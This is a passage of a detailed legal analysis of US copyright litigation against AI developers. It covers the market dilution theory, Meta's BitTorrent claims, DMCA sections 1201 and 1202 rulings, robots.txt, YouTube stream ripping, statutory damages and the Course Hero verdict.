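This practical argument is weaker than it looks because Common Crawl copied pages that people could read on the open web, whereas the books in Books3 came from a pirate site. A judge could count the use of a pirate collection against a developer without endangering web scraping in general. The argument about good faith is stronger, but a judge can ask why the developer didn't buy the books without considering its morals. If an ebook is for sale, a pirated download may replace a sale, which is an ordinary kind of market harm.

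### The market dilution theory

The authors suing Databricks and the publishers suing Anthropic rely on the market dilution theory that Chhabria proposed. They argue that training harms the market for their works if the model lets people produce large numbers of competing works, even if those works copy nothing protected.

Suppose a company copies 10,000 romance novels to train a model, and its customers use the model to publish 50,000 new romances. None of the new books borrows a character or passage, so none infringes, but readers buy some of them instead of the novels the company copied. Chhabria thought little-known writers would be most at risk. AI-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

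The music publishers can describe the harm more precisely because Spotify pays rightsholders a proportional share of royalties. They say their share shrinks when listeners play AI-generated songs.

EFF's main answer is that copyright protects an author's expression, not a share of the market. If fans of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels start buying AI-assisted romances instead, Quinn loses money, but she has no right to stop those books or be paid for them unless they are substantially similar to the protected parts of hers. EFF and Chamber of Progress add that human writers also learn from books they later compete with. Their example is Naomi Novik, who developed her skills by writing fan fiction and then published her own fantasy novels.

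They also rely on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which concerned a search tool that showed users snippets of scanned books. A user who only wanted a fact might find it in a snippet and never buy the book. The Second Circuit did not count such lost sales against Google, because copyright does not protect facts.

The Novik comparison does not resolve Chhabria's concern about scale, because a model lets one person produce an enormous number of books, while a novelist who learns from other people's books writes only a few. But *Authors Guild* is an obstacle for the authors because it suggests that a lost sale matters only if it results from taking protected expression. In September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled.

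### Using Cox against market dilution

EFF and Chamber of Progress also rely on *Cox* to argue against dilution. They say customers, not Databricks, would produce the competing novels, so the authors' theory would "collapse direct and secondary liability" if a judge counted those novels against Databricks. Responsibility for what customers do with a tool is a question of contributory or vicarious liability, not fair use. Under *Cox*, a company is not liable merely for serving the public while knowing that some customers will infringe.

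The argument has some appeal because the competing novels are lawful. It seems odd that a developer could escape liability when a customer copies a novel but lose its fair use defense because other customers write original ones. McSherry, one of EFF's lawyers on the brief, had made a similar point in her July interview.

The best reply is that the authors accuse Databricks of copying their own books and are not trying to hold it liable for anybody else's novel. Copying their books is infringement unless fair use excuses it, and the fourth fair use factor requires the judge to consider the effect of that copying on the market. Customers' decisions contribute to the effect, but the copying may still be one of its causes. Cox, by contrast, had no copying of its own for fair use to excuse.

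*Authors Guild* also supports this reply. Google had copied the books itself, and the court considered whether its snippets would satisfy users of the search tool and how that would affect sales, even though the users chose what to search for.

If the company, rather than its customers, used the model to write and sell the 50,000 romances, secondary liability would no longer be an issue, but the judge would still have to decide whether competition from noninfringing books counts as market harm. The company wins this point without *Cox* if such competition doesn't count, no matter who writes the books. If it does count, *Cox* is a poor reason to ignore the same books when customers write them.

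The customers' role may still matter as evidence. The authors have to show that people would use a model to publish competing fiction in large enough numbers to affect sales. That would be difficult if customers mostly used the model to summarize contracts.

EFF made much the same argument in a brief supporting Anthropic in April, a month after the *Cox* decision, but did not rely on *Cox*. It said that the use in question was Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build Claude, and that other people's uses of Claude "have no part in the fair use analysis". It cited the Betamax case for this, which is weak support because Sony had not copied any programs, and its customers did the taping that the Court found fair.

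Judge Charles Breyer has not ruled on the argument, because the court moved the hearing on the *Mosaic* motions from October 30 to December 18. PayAuthors reports that the hearing also covers nine requests to file outside briefs, apparently including this one, so he has not decided whether to accept it.

### The BitTorrent claims against Meta

Meta used BitTorrent to get books from shadow libraries, which are online collections of pirated books and papers. BitTorrent breaks a file into pieces, and each user uploads pieces to other users while downloading pieces from them. Users who upload more get faster downloads. Someone who has the whole file can keep uploading it, which users call seeding.

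A company that downloads a pirated novel this way may therefore also upload parts of it to strangers. Copyright owners say this uploading directly infringes their right to distribute their works and makes the company contributorily liable for the strangers' copying. Neither claim depends on whether training is fair use, although Meta argues that its purpose excuses the uploading too. A developer that bypassed technical locks to collect works may face a separate claim under the DMCA.

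Chhabria let the *Kadrey* authors add the contributory claim on March 25, 2026, hours after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. His order does not mention *Cox*. He granted the request "reluctantly", because the authors' lawyers could have made the claim in November 2024. He thought they had noticed it only when Entrepreneur Media, a business publisher, brought the same claim against Meta. He still allowed it because other authors in the proposed class might otherwise have lost the chance to bring it, and Meta had to defend against it in Entrepreneur Media's case anyway.

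He also suggested that the contributory claim might be stronger, because Meta might have a defense to the distribution claim based on how BitTorrent works. He did not describe the defense, but perhaps Meta could argue that it sent each stranger only fragments of a book, which might not count as distributing the book but could still have helped the stranger assemble a complete copy.

Ritti and Whitford report that on the day the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Meta notified Judge Chhabria of the decision and offered to file a brief on what it meant. He was then considering Meta's motion to dismiss in the Entrepreneur Media case. According to *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Meta also asked permission to bring *Cox* to Judge Lee's attention in the Strike 3 suit over adult films. Both judges let the contributory claims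 continue.

Chhabria ruled in Entrepreneur Media's favor within days. According to MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026), he found that the publisher had adequately alleged that Meta enabled others to infringe by downloading its works over BitTorrent, which necessarily involved uploading them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) notes that he did not cite *Cox* and discussed Meta's knowledge at length instead of its intent. The ruling is therefore weak authority on what *Cox* requires.

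Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did apply *Cox* when she ruled for Strike 3 in June, but to a different claim. Strike 3 alleges that internet addresses linked to Meta downloaded at least 2,396 of its films and kept distributing 1,335 of them for at least three days after obtaining complete copies. She held that the downloading and uploading were themselves the alleged infringement, so Strike 3 did not have to show that Meta had trained any particular model on the films. Strike 3's contributory claim is about infringement by Meta's employees, not by other BitTorrent users.

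Lee held that giving employees servers and network accounts would not be enough by itself after *Cox*. But Strike 3 had also alleged that Meta created an algorithm for downloading files and set up private cloud servers to run it, and she accepted these as active steps to encourage infringement. Her reasoning is a little confused, because she called the algorithm and servers "tools tailored to infringe" although such servers have many lawful uses. She also left open whether Strike 3 had alleged material contribution, as if that theory had survived *Cox*. The result is easier to defend, because an employer encourages its staff to infringe when it builds a system to download pirated films and has them run it.

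### Did Meta intend to help strangers infringe?

It would be harder to prove that Meta encouraged other BitTorrent users. Suppose its software takes pieces of a pirated novel from 40 strangers and sends pieces to 25 others. Meta wants the novel, and probably doesn't care whether the 25 others get it. If *Cox* applies, Meta's conduct looks more like indifference than inducement. Ritti and Whitford expected Meta to argue that BitTorrent is a general-purpose system with lawful uses, and that any uploading was automatic and incidental.

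The authors' best answer is that Meta allegedly sent parts of pirated books from its own servers, which is very different from supplying an internet connection. A piece of a pirated novel has few lawful uses, so the authors could ask the judge to look at what Meta supplied instead of at BitTorrent as a whole, as Judge Tigar did with NVIDIA's download scripts.

They could also argue that the *Cox* test does not apply, because it concerns the provider of a service and Meta was only another user of the network. Ritti and Whitford similarly thought that the comparison with Cox might be harder to draw in torrenting cases, because the authors object to Meta's own use of BitTorrent. This argument is reasonable, but a judge would then have to decide when someone who does not provide a service is contributorily liable. The judge might use material contribution as the test, though Justice Thomas's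 reluctance to expand secondary liability counts against that.

The distribution claim avoids the problem because it does not require intent. Meta argues fair use in response. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta calls the uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair purpose. Meta says that BitTorrent was a more efficient and reliable way to get the datasets, and the only way to get those from the shadow library Anna's Archive in bulk. It describes uploading as "an inherent characteristic" of BitTorrent.

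This defense helps the authors in one respect, because Meta can hardly deny that it uploaded if uploading is unavoidable. The defense also seems less useful against the contributory claim, where the alleged infringers are the strangers who downloaded from Meta. Someone who downloaded a novel to read it for free was not training a model, so Meta's purpose would not make that person's copying fair.

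Whether uploading was unavoidable is in dispute. Earlier evidence showed that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent seeding, though apparently not uploading during a download. Three other copyright owners suing Meta, including Chicken Soup for the Soul, tried to find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic had configured their BitTorrent software not to upload. They argued that, if so, uploading was a setting Meta had declined to change. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied their request in September 2026, reasoning that the owners' expert could test the software directly. But he ordered Meta to give the *Kadrey* authors a record of the commands typed on every server it had used for torrenting.

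On October 19, Hixson also ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download two shadow libraries or use BitTorrent to get them, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Their messages could be the best evidence of intent before the hearing on the uploading claims, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists for February 25, 2027. A message proposing to leave uploading on for faster downloads would undermine Meta's claim that it had no choice. But it would not show that Meta wanted strangers to get the books, which the authors must prove if *Cox* applies.

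## Claims over removed copyright notices and bypassed access controls

Even if a developer defeats the claims about its users and wins on fair use, it may still be liable under the DMCA for removing copyright management information (section 1202) or bypassing access controls (section 1201). McSherry called these sections "alive and kicking" in her interview with Broadband Breakfast.

*Cox* doesn't limit claims under section 1201 or 1202 because it decided only when a company is contributorily liable for someone else's infringement. Under those sections, a copyright owner sues the developer for its own wrong, such as deleting a copyright notice or bypassing an access control. Congress also wrote both sections, so Justice Thomas's reluctance to expand judge-made liability doesn't apply to them. *Cox* might matter if a contractor deleted the notice or bypassed the control, since the copyright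 owner could then need a theory of secondary liability against the developer.

### What a plaintiff must prove under section 1202

The statutory definition begins with a work's title, the name of its author or owner, and other information identifying it (Contreras, 2026, *AI Copyright Litigation Update*). It also includes license terms. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held in August that a web address can qualify if it clearly conveys the kind of information the statute lists.

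Section 1202(a) prohibits providing false copyright management information. Section 1202(b) prohibits removing or altering copyright management information without permission, and distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed that information without permission.

A plaintiff suing under 1202(b) must prove two mental states. The developer must have intentionally removed copyright management information or, if the claim is about distribution, known that it had been removed. The developer must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

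If a developer's software copies newspaper articles for training and keeps only the main text, the newspaper can probably show that the developer meant to discard the bylines. It is harder to show that the developer should have known this would help anyone infringe, because the developer can say it was only removing unneeded text. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), real estate software automatically stripped the data attached to two photographers' pictures. The photographers lost because the Ninth Circuit held that a general possibility of infringement was not enough.

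Claims over false information are even harder to win, because the defendant must have intended to help or conceal infringement. Law360's *Al Jazeera Beats DMCA Claim, For Now, In Storm Video Suit* reports that a California judge dismissed videographers' claim over false credits on weather footage for lack of that intent, but let them amend it.

### Whether a missing byline harms anyone

The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, alleging that it stripped copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT. OpenAI defeated the suit in November 2024 on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs in federal court have suffered, or be at real risk of, a concrete injury. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI*, Judge Colleen McMahon found no actual harm from the removal. She thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any particular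 article, given how much text OpenAI had used, and that the sites' real complaint was that OpenAI had not paid them.

Other judges have been more receptive to these claims. By the end of 2024, another judge in the same New York court had let the news site The Intercept proceed with a claim against OpenAI. In an article that Currier excerpts on a copyright blog, a lawyer wrote that most DMCA claims against AI developers had failed early until then. Judge Stein found in 2025 that Ziff Davis had standing because the harm it alleged closely resembled ordinary copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit found standing in *Doe v. GitHub* in September 2026 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. McMahon's ruling does not bind other judges, and lack of standing now looks like a weaker defense than it did in 2024.

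### Judge Stein's 2025 rulings

In April 2025 Stein ruled on section 1202 claims by the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* reports that he let the *Daily News* papers and the Center proceed with their claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information. He dismissed the *Times*'s removal claim against OpenAI and all three plaintiffs' removal claims against Microsoft. He also dismissed every claim that the companies had distributed copies without the information. All the dismissals were without prejudice.

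Ziff Davis did better in December, when both its removal claim and its distribution claim survived. Stein accepted the allegation that OpenAI had actual or constructive knowledge that removing copyright information could help users infringe (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

Constructive knowledge can no longer support a contributory claim, but *Cox* doesn't undermine Stein's reasoning on section 1202, because Congress wrote "reasonable grounds to know" into that section. A copyright owner can therefore still use some evidence of constructive knowledge, such as press reports of users extracting articles, in a section 1202 claim if it can also prove that the developer removed copyright management information.

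### Doe v. GitHub and the identical-copy dispute

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, often under licenses that require anyone who copies it to credit the author. Several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, AI tools that write code. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without their names and the license terms.

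Judge Tigar, who later ruled on NVIDIA's scripts, dismissed the section 1202 claim in 2024 because of an "identicality" requirement. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that the work missing its copyright information must be identical to the original. If Copilot reproduced a 40-line function without its license but renamed one variable, the programmer who wrote it would lose. Without a limit like this, though, anyone who wrote a similar work and left off the first author's name might be liable. Tigar let the programmers appeal immediately so that the Ninth Circuit could decide whether the requirement exists.

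The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that the tools create new works that never contained the information, and do not "remove or alter" it from a copy of an existing work. On this reasoning, a model that writes out a page from scratch without the author's name has not removed the name, unlike someone who cuts it off a photocopy. The programmers had included examples they called "essentially verbatim", so even a perfect copy would probably not have saved their claim.

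The distinction follows the statute's wording, since a company can only remove something that was there, but it will seem artificial to a programmer whose code appears without credit either way. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the ruling on behalf of EFF, which had filed a brief in the case with McSherry as one of its lawyers. The ruling makes her "alive and kicking" remark less true of section 1202 claims about output, at least in the western states.

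The ruling leaves open whether a developer violates section 1202 by removing copyright notices from the copies it uses for training. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the judges declined to consider this theory because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract.

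Anthropic cited the decision the next day when it asked Judge Lee to reject the music publishers' section 1202 claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The decision helps Anthropic much more if the publishers' evidence concerns lyrics that Claude produced than if it shows Anthropic deleting songwriters' names from its training text. No ruling on the claim has come to light.

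In August 2026 a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit alleging that Meta had removed copyright information from art used to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The judge allowed the artist to amend the complaint.

### Bypassing a lock and supplying the tools

Section 1201 treats bypassing a protection differently from supplying a tool for doing so. It also distinguishes access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which are meant to stop people from copying a work they can already see or hear.

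| Conduct | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | Prohibited, 1201(a)(1) | Not prohibited by section 1201 |
| Supplying a tool to bypass it | Prohibited, 1201(a)(2) | Prohibited, 1201(b) |

A developer that uses downloading software to collect training data can violate only section 1201(a)(1), so it has a complete defense if the protection controlled only copying. A company that gives such software to customers could face a trafficking claim whether the protection controlled copying or access.

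The trafficking rules are also stricter for suppliers than the *Cox* test. A supplier is liable if it designed its tool primarily to bypass protections, or if the tool has only limited commercially significant uses besides that. Under *Cox*, the supplier of a tool with some substantial lawful use would be liable only if it encouraged infringement.

### Why robots.txt is not an access control

Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI violated section 1201 because its crawler ignored robots.txt files, which websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. Sookman describes the ruling as the first on the question in AI copyright litigation.

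Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person must apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password fits that description. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, because a crawler can reach the page by ignoring the request. For the same reason, he held that ignoring the file was not circumvention.

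Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint with more damaging allegations. It said that OpenAI had publicly encouraged websites to use robots.txt against its crawler, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and then reconfigured the crawler to ignore them. Stein rejected the amendment as futile three days after the first ruling. A robots.txt file has no effect unless the crawler's developer chooses to obey it, so breaking a promise to obey does not make the file an access control.

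This reading of section 1201 seems right, though OpenAI's alleged conduct looks worse than the metaphor suggests. To get the statute's protection, a website needs a login, encryption or something else that blocks crawlers. Even a stronger barrier may not be enough for every plaintiff. Techdirt reports that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile.

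### Ripping audio and video from YouTube

Claims about YouTube have gone much further. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that software has to process before it can fetch a media file. Record companies suing the developer of the music generator Udio alleged that it got past this cipher with a "stream ripping" tool, which saves streamed songs as files, according to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026).

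Record companies are making a similar claim against Suno, which told them in discovery that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with the open-source tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. Suno objected that YouTube's protection is only a copy control (Saylor, 2026, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*). In August, the judge let the companies add the claim.

Suno's objection is serious. Anyone with a browser can play most songs on YouTube for free, so it seems odd to say that the cipher keeps people from reaching them. The copyright owners answer that the cipher protects the file, and that permission to play a stream isn't permission to obtain the file. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) describes the music industry's use of this argument against Yout, a ripping website. A Connecticut judge ruled against Yout in 2022,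 and the two sides were still arguing over the appeal in November 2025.

The cipher fits the statutory definition better than robots.txt does, because a downloader must process the cipher's code but can ignore a robots.txt request. Whether the result is "access" or "copying" depends on whether a court treats the work as the song people hear or the file that contains it.

YouTube creators have sued many AI companies. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) counts at least six new AI cases that month, most of them by online creators. One suit against Meta relies only on section 1201 and concerns a non-generative model.

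Creators have mostly survived motions to dismiss so far. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles judge let them proceed against Snap in August. ByteDance lost a similar motion in October, when the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Apple lost a week later, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), despite arguing that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the DMCA. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports the same result for a video generator company in New York. In all these cases, the creators still have to prove how the companies got the videos and what the protections do.

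### Is fair use a defense?

Neither section requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer infringed, so fair use is not an obvious defense. But it can defeat a section 1202 claim indirectly. Two days after ruling that Meta's training on the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books was fair use, Chhabria (2025) rejected their section 1202 claim. He reasoned that a company cannot intend to help or conceal infringement if the use it intends to help is fair, at least when the company also believed the use was fair.

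That reasoning works when the only alleged infringement is the training. Stein instead considered whether removing the information would help users infringe. If it would, a finding that training was fair use wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because the users' copying might still be unlawful. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Stein was ruling on a complaint and Chhabria ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. But they give developers quite different prospects.

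Courts are more openly divided over section 1201, which provides that nothing in it affects defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use". In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, the Second Circuit read this to mean that fair use remains a defense to infringement but not to bypassing access controls. The Federal Circuit partly disagreed in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), requiring a reasonable connection between the bypassing and infringement. The Ninth Circuit refused to require that connection in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), but did not decide whether fair use could be a defense.

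A developer in New York therefore has little reason to expect fair use to excuse ripping videos, while one in California can still argue that it does. Under a separate process created by Congress, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years for people who need to bypass access controls. The latest round began on June 9, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). These exemptions do not cover companies that supply the bypassing tools.

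### Statutory damages for 10,000 works

A plaintiff may choose statutory damages under both sections. The amounts below assume one violation for each of 10,000 works.

| Claim | Range | Minimum for 10,000 | Maximum for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | $200 to $2,500 per act | $2 million | $25 million |
| Section 1202 | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | $25 million | $250 million |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work | $7.5 million | $300 million |
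| Willful infringement | $750 to $150,000 per work | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |

A court can reduce the ordinary minimum to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Section 1202 has by far the highest minimum, but the maximum for willful infringement is six times the section 1202 maximum. The DMCA totals could also be higher than the table shows, because a developer might commit several violations with the same work.

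Registration can matter more than any of these ranges. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) points out that owners can get ordinary statutory damages only for works they registered before the infringement or within three months of publication, whereas section 1202 requires no registration. If an owner had registered only 100 of the 10,000 works in time, it could get at most $15 million in ordinary statutory damages for willful infringement, but the section 1202 minimum would still be $25 million.

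### The Course Hero verdict

Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) says that a major DMCA verdict could hint at what is coming in AI litigation. The verdict is almost certainly the one in *Post University v. Learneo*, in which a Connecticut jury awarded about $75.4 million on March 4. Learneo's website Course Hero sold access to exams, syllabi and assignments that users had uploaded. According to Thompson Coburn, the jury heard that Course Hero removed Post University's copyright information and added its own logos, watermarks and notices.

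The jury found 1,458 violations for false information and 1,557 for removing or altering the real information, and awarded the maximum of $25,000 for each. Bloomberg Government's *College Wins $75 Million in Course Hero Copyright Verdict* (2026) reports more than 30,000 violations, but that must be an error, since that many would have produced an award of over $750 million. Ordinary infringement of the university's five registered works added only $114.85. The jury also rejected Course Hero's fair use and safe harbor defenses for those five works.

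AI developers have good reason to notice the amount, but the facts differ from those of most AI suits. Course Hero altered existing documents, so there was copyright information to remove, and it put its own name on them. A chatbot that outputs an article without a byline neither alters an existing document nor puts its own name on one, and in the Ninth Circuit this does not violate section 1202(b).

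A developer that removes copyright notices from articles before training on them is closer to Course Hero, because both start with an existing copy. But Course Hero sold the altered documents to the public, while a developer usually doesn't release its training data. A plaintiff would therefore need better evidence that the missing notices helped someone infringe or concealed the developer's own infringement.
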